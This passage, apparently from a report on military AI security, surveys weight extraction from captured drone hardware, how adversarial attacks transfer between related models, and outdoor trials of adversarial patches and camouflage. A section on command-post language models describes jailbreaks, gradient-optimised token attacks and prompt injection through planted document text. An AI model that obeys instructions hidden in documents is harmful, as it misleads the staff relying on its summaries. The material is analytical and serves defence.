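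In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023) did this on two Nvidia boards, the Jetson Nano and the newer Jetson Orin Nano. The Orin Nano belongs to the same family as the computers that Ukrainian investigators have linked to Russian weapons. They targeted EfficientNet-B0, an ordinary image classifier with millions of parameters (weights, plus constants called biases).

| | Jetson Nano | Jetson Orin Nano |
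|---|---|---|
| Size of each weight | 16 bits | 8 bits |
| Time to record the signals | 10 days | 1 day |
| Time to align the recordings | 1 to 2 days | 1 day |
| Computing time per weight | 6 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Layers attacked successfully | first two | first |
| Parameters recovered | 9,564 | 316 |

Neither experiment came close to recovering a whole model. On the Jetson Nano, one set of recordings serves for all the weights, so recovering more of them mainly takes more computing time. At six minutes per weight, one machine would need more than 11 years to recover a million weights. The work is easy to divide, though, and a hundred machines would need about six weeks.

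The Orin Nano is harder to attack, despite its shorter recording time. In most layers it adds four products to the total in a single step, so the attacker has to guess four weights together, which means about 4.3 billion combinations instead of 256. Horvath and colleagues describe ways to simplify the problem by controlling the model's inputs, but have not shown that these work in deeper layers. They conclude that extracting a full model was beyond their own resources but within reach of a well-funded company or state. This conclusion is plausible for the older board but more of a conjecture for the Orin Nano.

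*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey of such attacks, cites the result as evidence that even commercial, closed-source GPU platforms are vulnerable. They are vulnerable in the sense that their weights leak, but that does not mean anyone has copied a working detector off a Jetson this way.

The value of recovered weights also depends on which layers they come from. Fine-tuning often leaves the first layers untouched. If a drone maker started from a public model and kept its early layers, an enemy could spend two weeks measuring a captured board and recover only weights that were already available online. That would help by confirming which public model the maker used, but the enemy would still lack the layers specific to the drone.

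Horvath and colleagues also assume that the attacker already knows the architecture, which a second line of research tries to recover. In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) measured the electromagnetic signals of Google's Edge TPU, a chip built to run models on small devices. They worked out the architecture one layer at a time by comparing the unknown model's signal with signals from candidate layers that they ran on the same hardware. On three well-known image models, they identified each layer's type, size and other settings with 99.91 percent accuracy, but they did not recover any weights.

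Their main advance is handling architectures that nobody has measured before. Earlier methods mostly recognised models from a known list. For example, *CNN architecture extraction on edge GPU*, a 2024 paper by the BarraCUDA group, combines timing with electromagnetic signals to tell architectures apart. Kurian and colleagues write that such an attack on the Jetson Nano does not extend to an unknown model.

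Dark Reading journalist Nate Nelson put the cost of the TPUXtract equipment at many thousands of dollars. An army could easily afford that, though it would be expensive for a hobbyist. The researchers reported the weakness to Google, according to their university, NC State.

An architecture without weights gives an attacker no gradients, so it is much less useful than the full model. It may add little even to a surrogate, since the RAND group's home-made surrogate did most of the damage with the wrong architecture. It would mainly help an attacker identify the public model it was derived from and prepare an attack on the weights. One group recovered architectures from a Google chip and the other recovered weights from Nvidia chips, so the two experiments do not add up to a complete extraction.

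Memory may be a better target than the signal even in the laboratory. Kurian and colleagues list an earlier "cold boot" attack on Intel's Neural Compute Stick 2, a plug-in accelerator for AI models. Memory chips keep their contents briefly after the power goes off, and the attack exploited this to recover the model's weights and rough layout, but not its layer types.

*Leaking at the Edge*, by Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, shows that signals from the Edge TPU can also be used to recover the data going into a model. This is a danger for medical devices and face scanners, but it is of little use to someone holding a captured drone, who can already choose what to put in front of the camera.

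### What a crash changes

All of these devices were intact and had a steady power supply. The examiners could take as long as they liked and buy another device if one broke. None of the experiments included a drone that had hit a tree, burned or lain in the rain for a week. The 62 percent from the phone study therefore cannot be used to estimate the share of downed drones that would yield a model.

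Damage to a captured device first rules out the methods that need the most working hardware. The enemy can copy an unencrypted file if little more than the storage chip survives, by reading the chip on another board. Copying a decrypted model from memory requires a computer that still starts and loads the model. Measuring the weights requires a computer that can run the model repeatedly, up to 20 million times for the hardest weights on the Jetson Nano. Encryption therefore adds more protection to a drone than to a phone, because a wreck with a working storage chip but a burned processor is useless to the enemy if the key is locked inside the processor.

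But the enemy has to succeed only once, and may have many wrecks to try. If one wreck in 50 is in good enough condition, the chance that at least one of 100 will be is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87 percent. Having more wrecks improves the odds because damage varies between them. If every unit of a product has the same design, though, the protection is equally strong in all 100, and any flaw the enemy finds in one will be in the others. So a force that loses many drones should not count on crashes to destroy its models, and has to rely on how the maker stores them.

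The time needed also varies widely. Sun and colleagues allowed hours for an app, while Horvath and colleagues spent more than ten days on the Jetson Nano before they could calculate the first weight. These times cover only the first part of exploitation.

### Protecting a model from whoever holds the device

Encryption at rest keeps the model scrambled in storage. This prevents someone from removing the storage chip and reading the model elsewhere, provided the key is not on the same chip. An attacker can still switch the device on and wait for it to decrypt the model, which is how the phone researchers obtained their models.

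A phone can require its owner's passcode before it decrypts anything, but a drone in flight often has nobody to enter one. If its power dips and its computer restarts while the radio link is jammed, it has to load the model again unaided. A sensor that guards a road for months has the same problem. A device that must restart alone has to contain everything needed to decrypt the model, so whoever captures the device captures all of that too. The maker can store the key deep in the processor, but the device will still use it to decrypt the model for whoever holds the device each time it starts.

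Secure boot addresses part of this. The processor checks a digital signature and refuses to start software that the maker has not signed, so the holder cannot start the device with their own program to decrypt the model and copy it out. An attacker may still be able to exploit mistakes in the signed software. Secure boot also would not have stopped the BarraCUDA measurements, since Horvath and colleagues assumed the software was secure and only took measurements while it ran. It might hinder an attack like TPUXtract, which requires loading other models onto the device, if the check covers model files as well as programs.

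A protected enclave is a walled-off part of the processor whose memory other programs cannot read. If the device decrypts the model only there, a copy of ordinary memory will not contain the decrypted model. Sun and colleagues consider such secure hardware the most promising protection, but they say app makers had not adopted it because an enclave cannot easily or efficiently use the phone's graphics processor, which 797 of the 1,468 apps with models used for speed. A drone's detector that has to search many frames a second depends on a graphics processor at least as much. Some designs keep the secret part in the enclave and send the heavy arithmetic to the graphics processor in encrypted form. In 2020 this research mostly concerned data centres, where power and weight matter less than on a drone.

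Even an enclave gives off signals as it works. Horvath and colleagues suggest shielding the chip, adding noise, randomising the order of the multiplications, or mixing random numbers into the calculation so that the signal no longer matches the weights. The last two slow the model down or make it harder to run in real time. Shielding seems the weakest defence for a captured device, because the holder can remove it. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) is about retrofitting Edge TPUs with such protection, so some defence research now covers the same chips as the attacks. Nvidia acknowledged the BarraCUDA findings and advised users to prevent physical access to their devices. That is sensible advice for a factory, but an army cannot follow it once a drone has come down behind enemy lines.

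Erasing the model when a device is lost would solve the problem if the device could detect the loss. An operator can send a wipe command, but many drones go missing because the link has failed. A sensor can trigger the wipe after a crash or when someone opens the case, but it needs power at that moment and must not trigger a wipe during a hard landing or a repair.

A crew could avoid the need for a trigger by loading the key just before launch, into memory that loses its contents without power. The drone would then carry an encrypted model and no permanent key, and a crash that disconnects the battery would make the model unreadable. However, a drone whose computer loses power in flight, even for a moment, could not reload its model. Crews would also have to keep keys near the front, where the enemy might capture them, and a drone that comes down gently with its battery connected would still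 hold its key. To decide whether the design is worth using, a maker would have to measure how often drones lose power in flight and how often they land intact.

Losing the key also stops the enemy from testing adversarial patterns on a captured drone, because the drone can no longer run its model. Locking the weights away, even with secure boot and a perfect enclave, does not prevent this testing if the drone still runs the model.

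## Computer experiments on transfer from a captured copy to other models

Units that do not run the captured model may still run a related one. A smaller drone may carry a compressed version, a later batch may carry an update that the maker retrained from the same public detector, and another company's drone may use a model with a different architecture. Most tests of how well attacks transfer between such models use files on a computer, so their success rates do not account for paint, weather or distance.

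### The same weights

Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, trained 60 classifiers to tell real photographs of faces from deepfakes, which are pictures that AI has generated or altered. There was one classifier for each combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining (a first round of training on a large general collection, before the model learns its actual task) and five sets of training pictures. For each classifier, the researchers altered 2,000 fake pictures so that it would classify them as real, then tested the altered pictures on all the other classifiers.

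The researchers used two attacks: AutoAttack, a standard package of methods, and CW-EOT, which applies the method behind the "rifle" turtle to small rotations, shifts and added noise. When they tested each attack on the same classifier they had built it for, AutoAttack succeeded on 99.8 percent of pictures and CW-EOT on almost 100 percent. These rates count only fakes that the classifier caught before the attack.

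Object detectors fail almost as completely. *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that find drones by their radio signals. Such a system turns a radio recording into a picture, and an ordinary vision model draws boxes around the signals in it. The researchers fine-tuned five public detectors for this task: four versions of YOLO, a popular family of fast detectors, and the older Faster R-CNN. Their attack adds a radio signal that hides one type of drone.

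Before the attack, the five detectors had an average precision between 0.90 and 0.98 for the Mavic 2 Zoom, a small commercial drone. Average precision is 1 when a detector finds every signal without false alarms and close to 0 when it finds hardly any. Attackers who had a detector's own weights reduced its score to between 0 and 0.08. Random noise made almost no difference, so the detectors failed because of the shape of the attack signal, not its power.

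### A compressed copy

Makers often shrink a model to fit a small computer. Pruning removes weights or whole units that contribute little, and quantisation stores each number with fewer bits. Both change the weights, so an attack built on the full model is not strictly a white-box attack on the compressed one.

Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019), in *To Compress or Not to Compress*, tested whether compression affects the transfer of attacks between models. In one of their examples, which resembles the capture of a drone, an intelligence agency buys consumer security cameras, studies the compressed model inside, and uses it to defeat government products derived from the same full model. The researchers took two small classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for small colour pictures in ten classes, and compressed each to different degrees. They then tried attacks made on the compressed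 models against the full models, and the reverse.

Quantisation hardly affected the attacks as long as the models kept more than 8 bits. At 4 bits the models became slightly harder to fool, mainly because so few bits cut off the largest values. Attacks built on very heavily pruned models stopped working on the full model. The paper's results and list of findings both support this, though its conclusion states the opposite. This hardly helps a maker, because models pruned so heavily also lose too much accuracy to be worth fielding. In the BarraCUDA experiments on Nvidia's Jetson boards, the models had 16-bit and 8-bit weights. If a maker compresses a detector only that far, attacks will probably carry over almost unchanged.

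Matachana, Co and colleagues (2020) explicitly describe the capture scenario in *Robustness and Transferability of Universal Attacks on Compressed Models*, in which an attacker acquires a device, extracts the compressed model and uses it against the full version. They tested universal perturbations, single changes that work on many pictures, on compressed versions of one classifier. When they pruned the model after training, attacks built on the pruned version harmed the full model as much as attacks built on the full model itself. When they pruned it during training, attacks built on the pruned version did only about half as much harm, presumably because it had learned to rely on different features. Pruning during training also reduced accuracy on pictures of everyday objects from 94 to 80 percent, but barely changed it on pictures of house numbers.

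In the same study, attacks on quantised models that classified everyday objects oddly worked better when the attacker built them without the target's weights. Attacks built on a model quantised to 2 to 4 bits made that same model mislabel 54 to 63 percent of pictures, while attacks built on the full or pruned versions made it mislabel 67 percent or more.

Matachana and colleagues attribute this to gradient masking. Coarse rounding spoils the gradient that an attacker follows but leaves the weakness in place, so an attacker who finds it with a smoother model can still exploit it. An enemy who captures a heavily quantised detector might therefore benefit from reconstructing or guessing the full-precision original. A maker who tests a compressed model only with attacks computed on that model will overestimate its safety. The effect did not appear on house numbers, so it depends on the task.

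Compression may even add weaknesses. Barsbey, Ribeiro and colleagues show in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* that it can leave a network highly sensitive in a small number of ways. The two transfer experiments above used classifiers on tiny images. A detector has to draw boxes around objects as well as name them, and rounding could affect the two tasks differently.

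### A model fine-tuned from the same public model

Two drones may carry different weights derived from the same public model. How much the weights still have in common depends on how much of that model each maker retrained.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability*, attacked models retrained from a parent model, using only the parent. Suppose a maker keeps the first 15 of the parent's 16 layers and retrains the last. The attacker alters a picture of one person until the output of layer 15 closely matches its output for a picture of someone else. The last layer receives only that output, so it gives nearly the same result for both pictures, whatever its weights are. The researchers kept the changes too small for people to notice.

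| Task | Layers that the maker retrained | Success with a chosen wrong label (%) | Success with any wrong label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | last of 16 | 92.6 | 100 |
| Irises | last of 16 | 95.9 | 100 |
| Traffic signs | last 6 of 16 | 43.7 | 95.4 |
| Flowers | all 50 | 1.1 | 37.3 |

The 100 percent success rate for irises overstates the attack's strength, because almost any noise caused errors in that model. The four tasks also differ in parent model and in how large a change the attack was allowed to make, so the table only suggests that retraining more layers helps.

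The kind of attack mattered as much as the choice of surrogate, because an attacker has to target the layers that the parent and its descendants share. When Wang and colleagues instead ran an ordinary white-box attack aimed at the parent's own labels, fewer than 0.3 percent of the pictures fooled the descendants.

Developers cannot always retrain a whole model. With 50 photographs of each person instead of 90, retraining only the last layer of the face model gave almost 98 percent accuracy, but retraining two more layers cut accuracy to 19 percent. A drone maker with few pictures of a new vehicle could face the same choice, and would presumably retrain only the last layer.

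Later experiments cast doubt on how well fine-tuning every layer protects a model. *Renofeation* (2020) reports that an attack designed for models with a retrained last layer also fools fully fine-tuned models. Models trained from random initial weights were much more robust, but often much less accurate. In *Headless Horseman* (2020), an attack that used only the target's early layers lowered a small classifier's accuracy by over 40 percent.

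*With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) is the closest match to the case of a captured drone and others running related models. The researchers fine-tuned 352 models from 21 public backbones, which are pretrained networks that others build on. They took each model in turn as the target and used other models from the same backbone to build attacks on it, which gave about 20,000 pairs.

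Attacks built using sibling models succeeded almost as often as white-box attacks when only the target's last layers were new. Retraining the whole target made these attacks substantially less effective. Whether the sibling was trained on the same images as the target had a smaller effect, and the number of new layers on top of the backbone made almost no difference.

Their simplest attack used only the public backbone, without a sibling. It changed a picture until the backbone's internal description of it no longer resembled the original. It beat almost all the sibling attacks and came close to white-box success, even on fully retrained models. This is hard to reconcile with the 37 percent for flowers in the table above, possibly because Wang and colleagues' attack had to imitate one of a few chosen pictures, while the newer attack could move the internal description away from the original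 in any direction.

Arakelyan and colleagues also claim to outperform strong black-box methods, but the result is less impressive because they allowed the black-box method only ten queries per picture. They say such methods usually need between 1,000 and 100,000.

The problem extends beyond pictures of objects to models that read brain signals. *SW-ProxyCE* (2026) finds that keeping a fine-tuned model of this kind private does not necessarily stop attacks built on its public parent. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) aims for a single attack that survives fine-tuning and makes any descendant of a public model give a wrong answer chosen by the attacker.

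### The same architecture, trained separately

In a side test, Zhao and colleagues trained the same architecture twice from different random starting points, so neither model was a copy of the other. Between these models, 7 percent of attacks transferred for digits and 60 percent for colour pictures. They deliberately chose attack methods that transfer poorly, and the one in this test looks for the smallest change that alters the label, so an attacker who accepts larger changes should do better. Zhang, Xu and colleagues reported 6.5 percent for copies of a road-sign classifier, which is close to the lower of these rates.

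Mamede and colleagues could isolate fairly well which shared properties make an attack transfer, because they could compare pairs of the 60 deepfake classifiers that differed in one respect and matched in the others. With AutoAttack, sharing the exact architecture raised the success rate by 22 percentage points, sharing the pretraining by 9, and sharing the training pictures by 3. With CW-EOT, shared pretraining added the most, at 21 points, followed by shared training pictures at 19 and shared architecture at 13.

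The CW-EOT figures are probably the better guide for a painted vehicle, since a pattern that has to work from many angles must be built in much the same way. If so, a maker who changes the architecture but keeps the same pretraining and photographs loses much of the benefit. This fits the theory that models learn fragile features from their training data. But the researchers trained each combination only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

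### A different architecture

Attacks on the deepfake classifiers succeeded 7 percent of the time with AutoAttack and 20 percent with CW-EOT, averaged over all the other classifiers in the set as surrogates. An enemy who picks one surrogate at random would have about the same success rates.

An enemy who can try several altered versions of a picture would do better. Mamede and colleagues also counted a picture as a success if any of its altered versions fooled the target. They excluded surrogate models that had the target's architecture or its full set of training pictures. That left 30 or 40 surrogates, each used with two attacks, for 60 to 80 attempts per picture. At least one attempt fooled the target for 64 percent of pictures. The researchers treat this as an upper bound, because an attacker who never sees the target's answers does not know which attempt will work.

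But an enemy with a working captured drone can see the model's outputs, and could use public models to make a few dozen patterns, show them to the drone's camera and keep the best. The gain would be smaller than the 64 percent figure suggests, because a truck carries the same pattern from every angle and cannot change it for each frame.

The radio experiment measured how well attacks on object detectors transfer between YOLO generations and to a different family of detectors. The table shows average precision for the Mavic 2 Zoom, so a low number means a successful attack. "Other recordings" are those the target was not trained on.

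| What the attacker had | YOLOv5 | YOLOv8 | YOLOv9 | YOLOv11 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| The target's own weights | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| The same detector, fine-tuned on other recordings | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.35 |
| All five detectors, fine-tuned on other recordings | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| Only the four other detectors | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.53 |

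The attacks were much weaker without the exact weights, but having the right architecture then made little difference. Average precision across the five columns was 0.49 when the attackers had the same detector fine-tuned on other recordings, and 0.52 when they had only the other four detectors. On YOLOv9 and YOLOv11, the attack from other architectures was stronger. The comparison is uneven because one attack used a single surrogate and the other used four. But it suggests that a force gains little by moving from YOLOv8 to YOLOv11 if the enemy can attack several public detectors at once.

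These were pictures of radio signals, and camera images may behave differently. Quaranta's master's thesis (2025), *Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Deep-Learning Based UAV Detection*, is closer to the military case. He tried to hide drones from YOLOv5, v8 and v10 and found that patches from earlier research had limited effect. He then used the detectors' weights to build his own patches, and a pattern repeated over the drone's whole surface worked far better than a single patch. Part of the earlier patches' weakness may therefore come from covering too little of the drone rather than from poor transfer. The thesis is weaker evidence than the radio experiment because it has not gone through journal or conference review.

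The next table lists the rates by distance from the attacker's model. Figures are comparable only within a column, because the columns differ in task, attack and measure. The last column is an exception, because its figures for fine-tuned models come from Wang and colleagues and those for separately trained models come from Zhao and colleagues, and the two are not comparable. The other columns come from Gazit and colleagues (the average precision lost, as a share of the score without an attack), Mamede and colleagues (AutoAttack only) and Matachana and colleagues (pictures of everyday objects).

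| Relation of the target to the attacker's model | Radio images (%) | Deepfakes (%) | Quantised models (%) | Other experiments (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights | 97 | 99.8 | 54–63 | – |
| Compressed copy | – | – | 67 or more | – |
| Fine-tuned from the same public model | 48 | 21–32, with the row below | – | 37–100 |
| Same architecture, trained separately | – | 21–32, with the row above | – | 7 and 60 |
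| Different architecture | 45 | mostly 15 or less | – | – |

The deepfake figure covers two rows because the researchers averaged over all pairs with the same architecture, whether or not they shared pretraining.

### What capture adds when the detector has a public parent

If a maker fine-tunes a public detector, the enemy can build a partial surrogate before it captures a drone, by downloading the original detector and training it on photographs of its own vehicles. It can then use the surrogate to build attacks. Capture again adds w − p, where p is now the success rate of these attacks.

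That difference varies widely between experiments. In Huang and Chen's tests on phone models, using the extracted file instead of the public parent raised attack success by 14 to 44 percentage points. In the radio experiment, the attackers removed 97 percent of average precision with the real weights and 63 percent with five fine-tuned public detectors, a gap of 34 points. Wang and colleagues' results imply that capturing a model with only a new last layer adds almost nothing, at least if the attacker does not care which wrong label the model gives.

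Average precision may also exaggerate the gap. It summarizes a detector's performance over all confidence thresholds, but a fielded detector uses one threshold and discards any box below it. In an office, Gazit and colleagues broadcast the signal they had built using the five public detectors, with the drone 3 to 7 metres from the antenna and the detectors' threshold at 0.4. The YOLO detectors missed at least 99.5 percent of the Mavic 2 Zoom's signals in 11 of 12 tests, and Faster R-CNN missed 88 to 91 percent. The attackers did not have the targets' weights, but with miss rates this high, the weights could hardly have helped.

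This result is less general than it looks, because the surrogates were trained on recordings of the same four types of drone, made with the same receiver in the same shielded room as the targets' recordings. An enemy would have to collect its own data, which would match less well. The attack also worked unevenly on other drones. The researchers describe those results as typically similar, but for the Mavic Pro, average precision stayed at 0.90 with YOLOv5 and 0.92 with Faster R-CNN, so the attack did little or nothing. In such cases, the real weights could be very valuable to an enemy.

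The enemy also has to know which public model to download. Wang and colleagues showed that an attacker can identify this parent model from the captured model's output scores on a handful of specially made pictures. They identified the parent of all seven models they tried and could tell apart two releases of the same parent. The method worked only when the maker had retrained just the last layer. Someone holding a captured drone that still runs might therefore be able to identify its parent model without extracting the weights, if they can read the scores behind the detection boxes.

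Capturing a model may help an enemy even less once the model has been updated. Arakelyan and colleagues trained pairs of models from one backbone with the same recipe, changing only the batch size, the number of pictures processed at once during training. Each pair resembles a captured detector and its next version. Attacks built on the first model were no better on average against the second than attacks built on the public backbone. The comparison somewhat favours the backbone, because the researchers used a different kind of attack on it, which an enemy could also use on the captured copy. Still, if the result holds for drone detectors, an enemy facing an updated model could use the public backbone instead of the captured copy and lose very little.

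Capture therefore does the most damage when the maker trained the detector from scratch or fully retrained it on private photographs, which are also the most expensive ways to build one. A small company that assembles cheap drones is more likely to have fine-tuned a public model. In that case, a wrecked drone may mainly help the enemy test its adversarial patterns before painting them.

### Language models from an overrun command post

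An attack on a language model has to replace whole tokens, the words and word fragments that the model reads. Gradients still help, because the model turns each token into a list of numbers, and the gradient with respect to those numbers gives a rough estimate of which replacements would push the output towards what the attacker wants. A program tries the most promising replacements on the model, keeps the best and repeats. Because the estimate is rough, the search takes many runs, but anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model as often as they like. The resulting text often looks like gibberish. Requiring it to read naturally makes it less conspicuous but leaves the program fewer replacements to choose from.

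An attacker can use the public parent of an open-weight model as a partial surrogate for a version retrained on military data, as with the fine-tuned detectors. *One Leak Away* (2025) studies this for jailbreaks, inputs that get a model to ignore its safety training, and finds that the parent's internal representations predict which attacks will survive fine-tuning. This supports the idea that language models also inherit weaknesses from their parents. It is weak evidence about models used in command posts, because answering a forbidden question is a different kind of failure from leaving an ambush out of a summary.

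Attacks can also transfer to models that read pictures as well as text. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), researchers altered images using several public versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions. The images misled commercial models whose weights the researchers did not have, and still worked after common kinds of degradation. A staff that feeds drone photographs to a local model therefore cannot assume that keeping the model's weights secret is enough to protect it.

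An enemy can reach a model that has no network connection through the documents staff give it. Staff may ask the model to summarise captured papers, intercepted messages or social media posts, some of which the enemy wrote. The enemy could plant optimised text in these, or an instruction in plain words, for example telling the model to treat the rest of the document as unimportant.

On this route, a scanning error, a translation or a program that splits long documents can break optimised text, because it depends on exact tokens. A plain instruction survives these steps better and requires neither gradients nor a captured laptop. Whether it works depends on how readily the model follows instructions it finds in a document.

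The most useful thing on a captured laptop may therefore be the setup around the model, which may include the staff's standing instructions to the model, the software that prepares documents for it, and examples of the summaries the staff expect. With these, the enemy can run a planted report through the same steps and read roughly what the staff would read. Standing instructions are only text, unlike weights, so the staff can rewrite them the same day if they know the laptop is gone.

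## Outdoor trials of patterns, decoys and camouflage

An enemy who has copied a detector and computed a pattern that defeats it has only an image file. The enemy must then print or paint the pattern and put it on a truck outdoors, where a drone's camera turns it back into pixels. Those pixels never quite match the file, so the attack can lose some of its effect.

### From an image file to a painted truck

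A screen can show colours that ink and paint cannot, so attackers usually add a penalty, the non-printability score, to the quantity they minimise. The score adds up the distances from each pixel's colour to the nearest printable colour. A second penalty, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. This favours smoother patterns over fine speckle, which a camera would blur together anyway.

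Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, varied the weight of the smoothing penalty in a computer experiment with strips around a car. The strips reduced the detector's confidence that an object was present by 33 percent without smoothing, about 80 percent with moderate smoothing, and 47 percent with very heavy smoothing.

An object of size s at distance d spans about f·s/d pixels, where f depends on the lens and sensor. Suppose a detector needs 20 pixels along a 6-metre truck to recognise it. At the greatest distance where it can do so, a 1.2-metre poster on the roof is 4 pixels long, which is too few to show much of a calculated pattern. Paint over the whole truck would span all 20 pixels. A better camera enlarges the truck and the poster in the same proportion, so the poster is still 4 pixels long when the truck is 20. When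 the drone has covered nine tenths of the distance to the truck, the poster is 40 pixels long, and the same pattern has to work at that scale too.

Averaging over viewpoints during design, as in the turtle experiment, helps a pattern work across the range of angles and lighting the attacker chose. Motion blur is harder to predict. A vehicle crossing the view at 20 metres per second moves 4 centimetres during a 1/500 second exposure, which smears any finer detail. Mud changes the attacker's computed colours differently on every vehicle.

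A drone also sees the truck in many frames. If a pattern hid it in 95 percent of them and the frames were independent, the chance of hiding it in all of 100 frames, or four seconds of video at 25 frames a second, would be 0.95¹⁰⁰, about 0.6 percent. The real chance is higher because consecutive frames look alike, and some systems may wait for several detections in a row before they react. Still, the pattern has to keep working for the crew to stay hidden from a detector. An attack on a tracker can benefit from the sequence of frames. Xie and colleagues explain that the tracker searches an area whose size depends on its last box, so one wrong box affects the next search.

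### Patches over aircraft, on the computer

In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection*, Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020) tried to hide parked aircraft from a detector for overhead images. Most of the team came from TNO, a Dutch research organisation, and some were staff of the Dutch Ministry of Defence. They had in mind a system that sorts drone footage and shows an operator only what it detects, so the operator would never see an aircraft that the detector missed.

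The experiment was entirely simulated. The researchers used the weights of YOLOv2, an early YOLO detector, to design the patches, and a program pasted them onto aircraft in existing images from Google Earth and satellites. The table gives the detector's average precision, counting its detections on the unaltered images as 100 percent.

| Patch | Random pattern (%) | Optimised pattern (%) |
|---|---|---|
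| On the aircraft, a fifth of its box in width and height | 52.3 | 5.6 |
| On the aircraft, a tenth of its box in width and height | 94.0 | 37.8 |
| Beside the aircraft, a fifth of its box in width and height | 99.0 | 83.3 |

The small patch is the best evidence that the pattern itself matters, since a random patch of the same size had little effect. A less colourful version worked much less well, which is a problem for an army that would prefer brown and green so it can also hide from people.

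Each patch took about 30 hours to compute on one gaming graphics card, so computing may be a small part of the time needed to exploit a captured model. Adhikari and colleagues expected a printed patch to have a similar effect on a real aircraft, but had not tested one.

### Patches on and around cars, outdoors

Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, printed their patterns and filmed them with real cars. They fine-tuned YOLOv3 on overhead pictures of cars and used its weights to design a roof poster of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres. They also designed three paper strips, each 3.2 metres long and 20 centimetres wide, to lay on the ground around a car. They filmed in a side street from a building at a height of 40 metres, and in a car park from a drone at 60 metres.

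The table shows how much the patterns lowered the detector's confidence. Each outdoor figure is an average over the video frames of one car in one set of conditions.

| Pattern and site | Drop on the computer (%) | Drop outdoors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Roof poster, side street | 71 | six results from 66 to 80 |
| Roof poster, car park | 88 | 25, 49 and 79 |
| Strips around the car, side street | 81 | 25 and 57 |

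The two columns are calculated slightly differently. On the computer, the researchers compared the same picture with and without the pattern, but outdoors they had to compare separate videos. The paper gives the largest outdoor drop as 85 percent, but the largest in its table of results is 80 percent.

On the side street, the roof poster worked about as well as it had on the computer. The strips did better than the poster on the computer but worse than it outdoors. Woo and Lee suggest that this is because the strips change the car's surroundings. A slightly misplaced strip or a new camera angle changes how the strips line up with the car, whereas a poster on the roof moves with it. Strips would be easier for an attacker to use, because a driver could park inside a pattern already on the ground.

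The roof poster's results in the car park varied too much for an average to be useful. The blue car, in shade, lost 79 percent of its score, while the white car, in sunlight, lost 25 percent. On the side street, the white car had lost 72 percent in sunlight. The height, camera and poster all differed between the sites, so it is unclear which caused the change. Movement had less effect, with moving cars on the side street losing at most about nine percentage points less than parked ones.

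A 25 percent drop in score may not hide a car. Most cars in the car park scored above 0.9 without a poster, and reducing 0.9 by a quarter still leaves about 0.67. When the researchers collected their pictures, they counted any score above 0.5 as a detection.

Du and colleagues also did not film a random poster outdoors, so their trial does not show how much of the effect came from the optimised pattern and how much from covering the roof. On the computer, random posters lowered the score by 29 percent on the side street and 51 percent in the car park. Two of the three outdoor reductions in the car park were smaller than 51 percent, so the optimisation may have contributed nothing to them.

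Woo and Lee's computer tests, which used the same kind of detector and patterns, strengthen this doubt. A roof poster with a random pattern cut average precision from 56 to 20 percent, and an optimised one cut it to 6, so the random one produced nearly three quarters of the drop. Woo and Lee attribute the drop mainly to optimisation. That fits their confidence scores, which fell 73 percent with the optimised poster and 29 percent with the random one, but not the precision figures. If a random poster does nearly as well in practice, a captured model gives an attacker little extra. The outdoor results in their paper are Du and colleagues' figures, not a second trial.

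It is unclear whether designing patterns with simulated weather makes them more effective. Both groups found that patterns designed with simulated rain, snow and fog lowered the detector's confidence less than patterns designed without them. By average precision, however, Woo and Lee's weather-trained patterns did slightly better. Without a pattern, simulated weather cut the detector's average precision from 56 to 34 percent, so bad weather alone gives a vehicle some protection.

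Du and colleagues made the outdoor trial easier for the attacker by designing each pattern with hundreds of photographs of the place where they later tested it. An army could also photograph its own positions from the air, but a truck that drives elsewhere would carry its poster into scenes that the designers had not photographed. *AdvScene* (2026) proposes judging patches by how well they work across scenes, which would be a more useful measure for moving vehicles.

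### Camouflage over the whole vehicle

Painting the whole vehicle gives the attacker more pixels at long range and keeps the pattern visible from more angles. However, a colour on the door that helps the attack from the side may weaken it from above. Woo and Lee cite a 2025 method by Liang and colleagues that addresses such conflicts between viewpoints, as well as changes in light.

*R-PGA* (2026) designs camouflage in simulation, using relightable 3D Gaussian splatting. Gaussian splatting uses photographs to model an object as a cloud of small, soft-edged coloured blobs, which a program can draw from new angles. With a relightable model, the program can also change the light, so the attacker can prepare for both noon and dusk. Someone still has to paint the pattern onto a curved, dirty vehicle whose windows and tyres cannot carry it.

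Du and colleagues observed in 2021 that earlier work on fully covered cars had gone no further than simulators and toy cars. A toy car can reproduce the viewing angle and, with the camera at the right distance, the number of pixels, but it is a poor test of haze, vibration and motion blur. Du and colleagues' own trial used real cars but covered only the roof or the ground beside them.

### FlyTrap: an umbrella that draws the drone in

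Xie and colleagues, of the University of California, Irvine, call their umbrella attack FlyTrap. In their threat model, the attacker finds out which drone the other side flies, buys one and reverse engineers it to obtain the tracker. This is the civilian equivalent of recovering a drone from a field, but easier because the purchased drone is undamaged. The researchers tested the attack on a drone they built around public trackers, whose weights they already had, and then on three commercial drones whose weights they did not have. They did not extract a tracker from a purchased drone.

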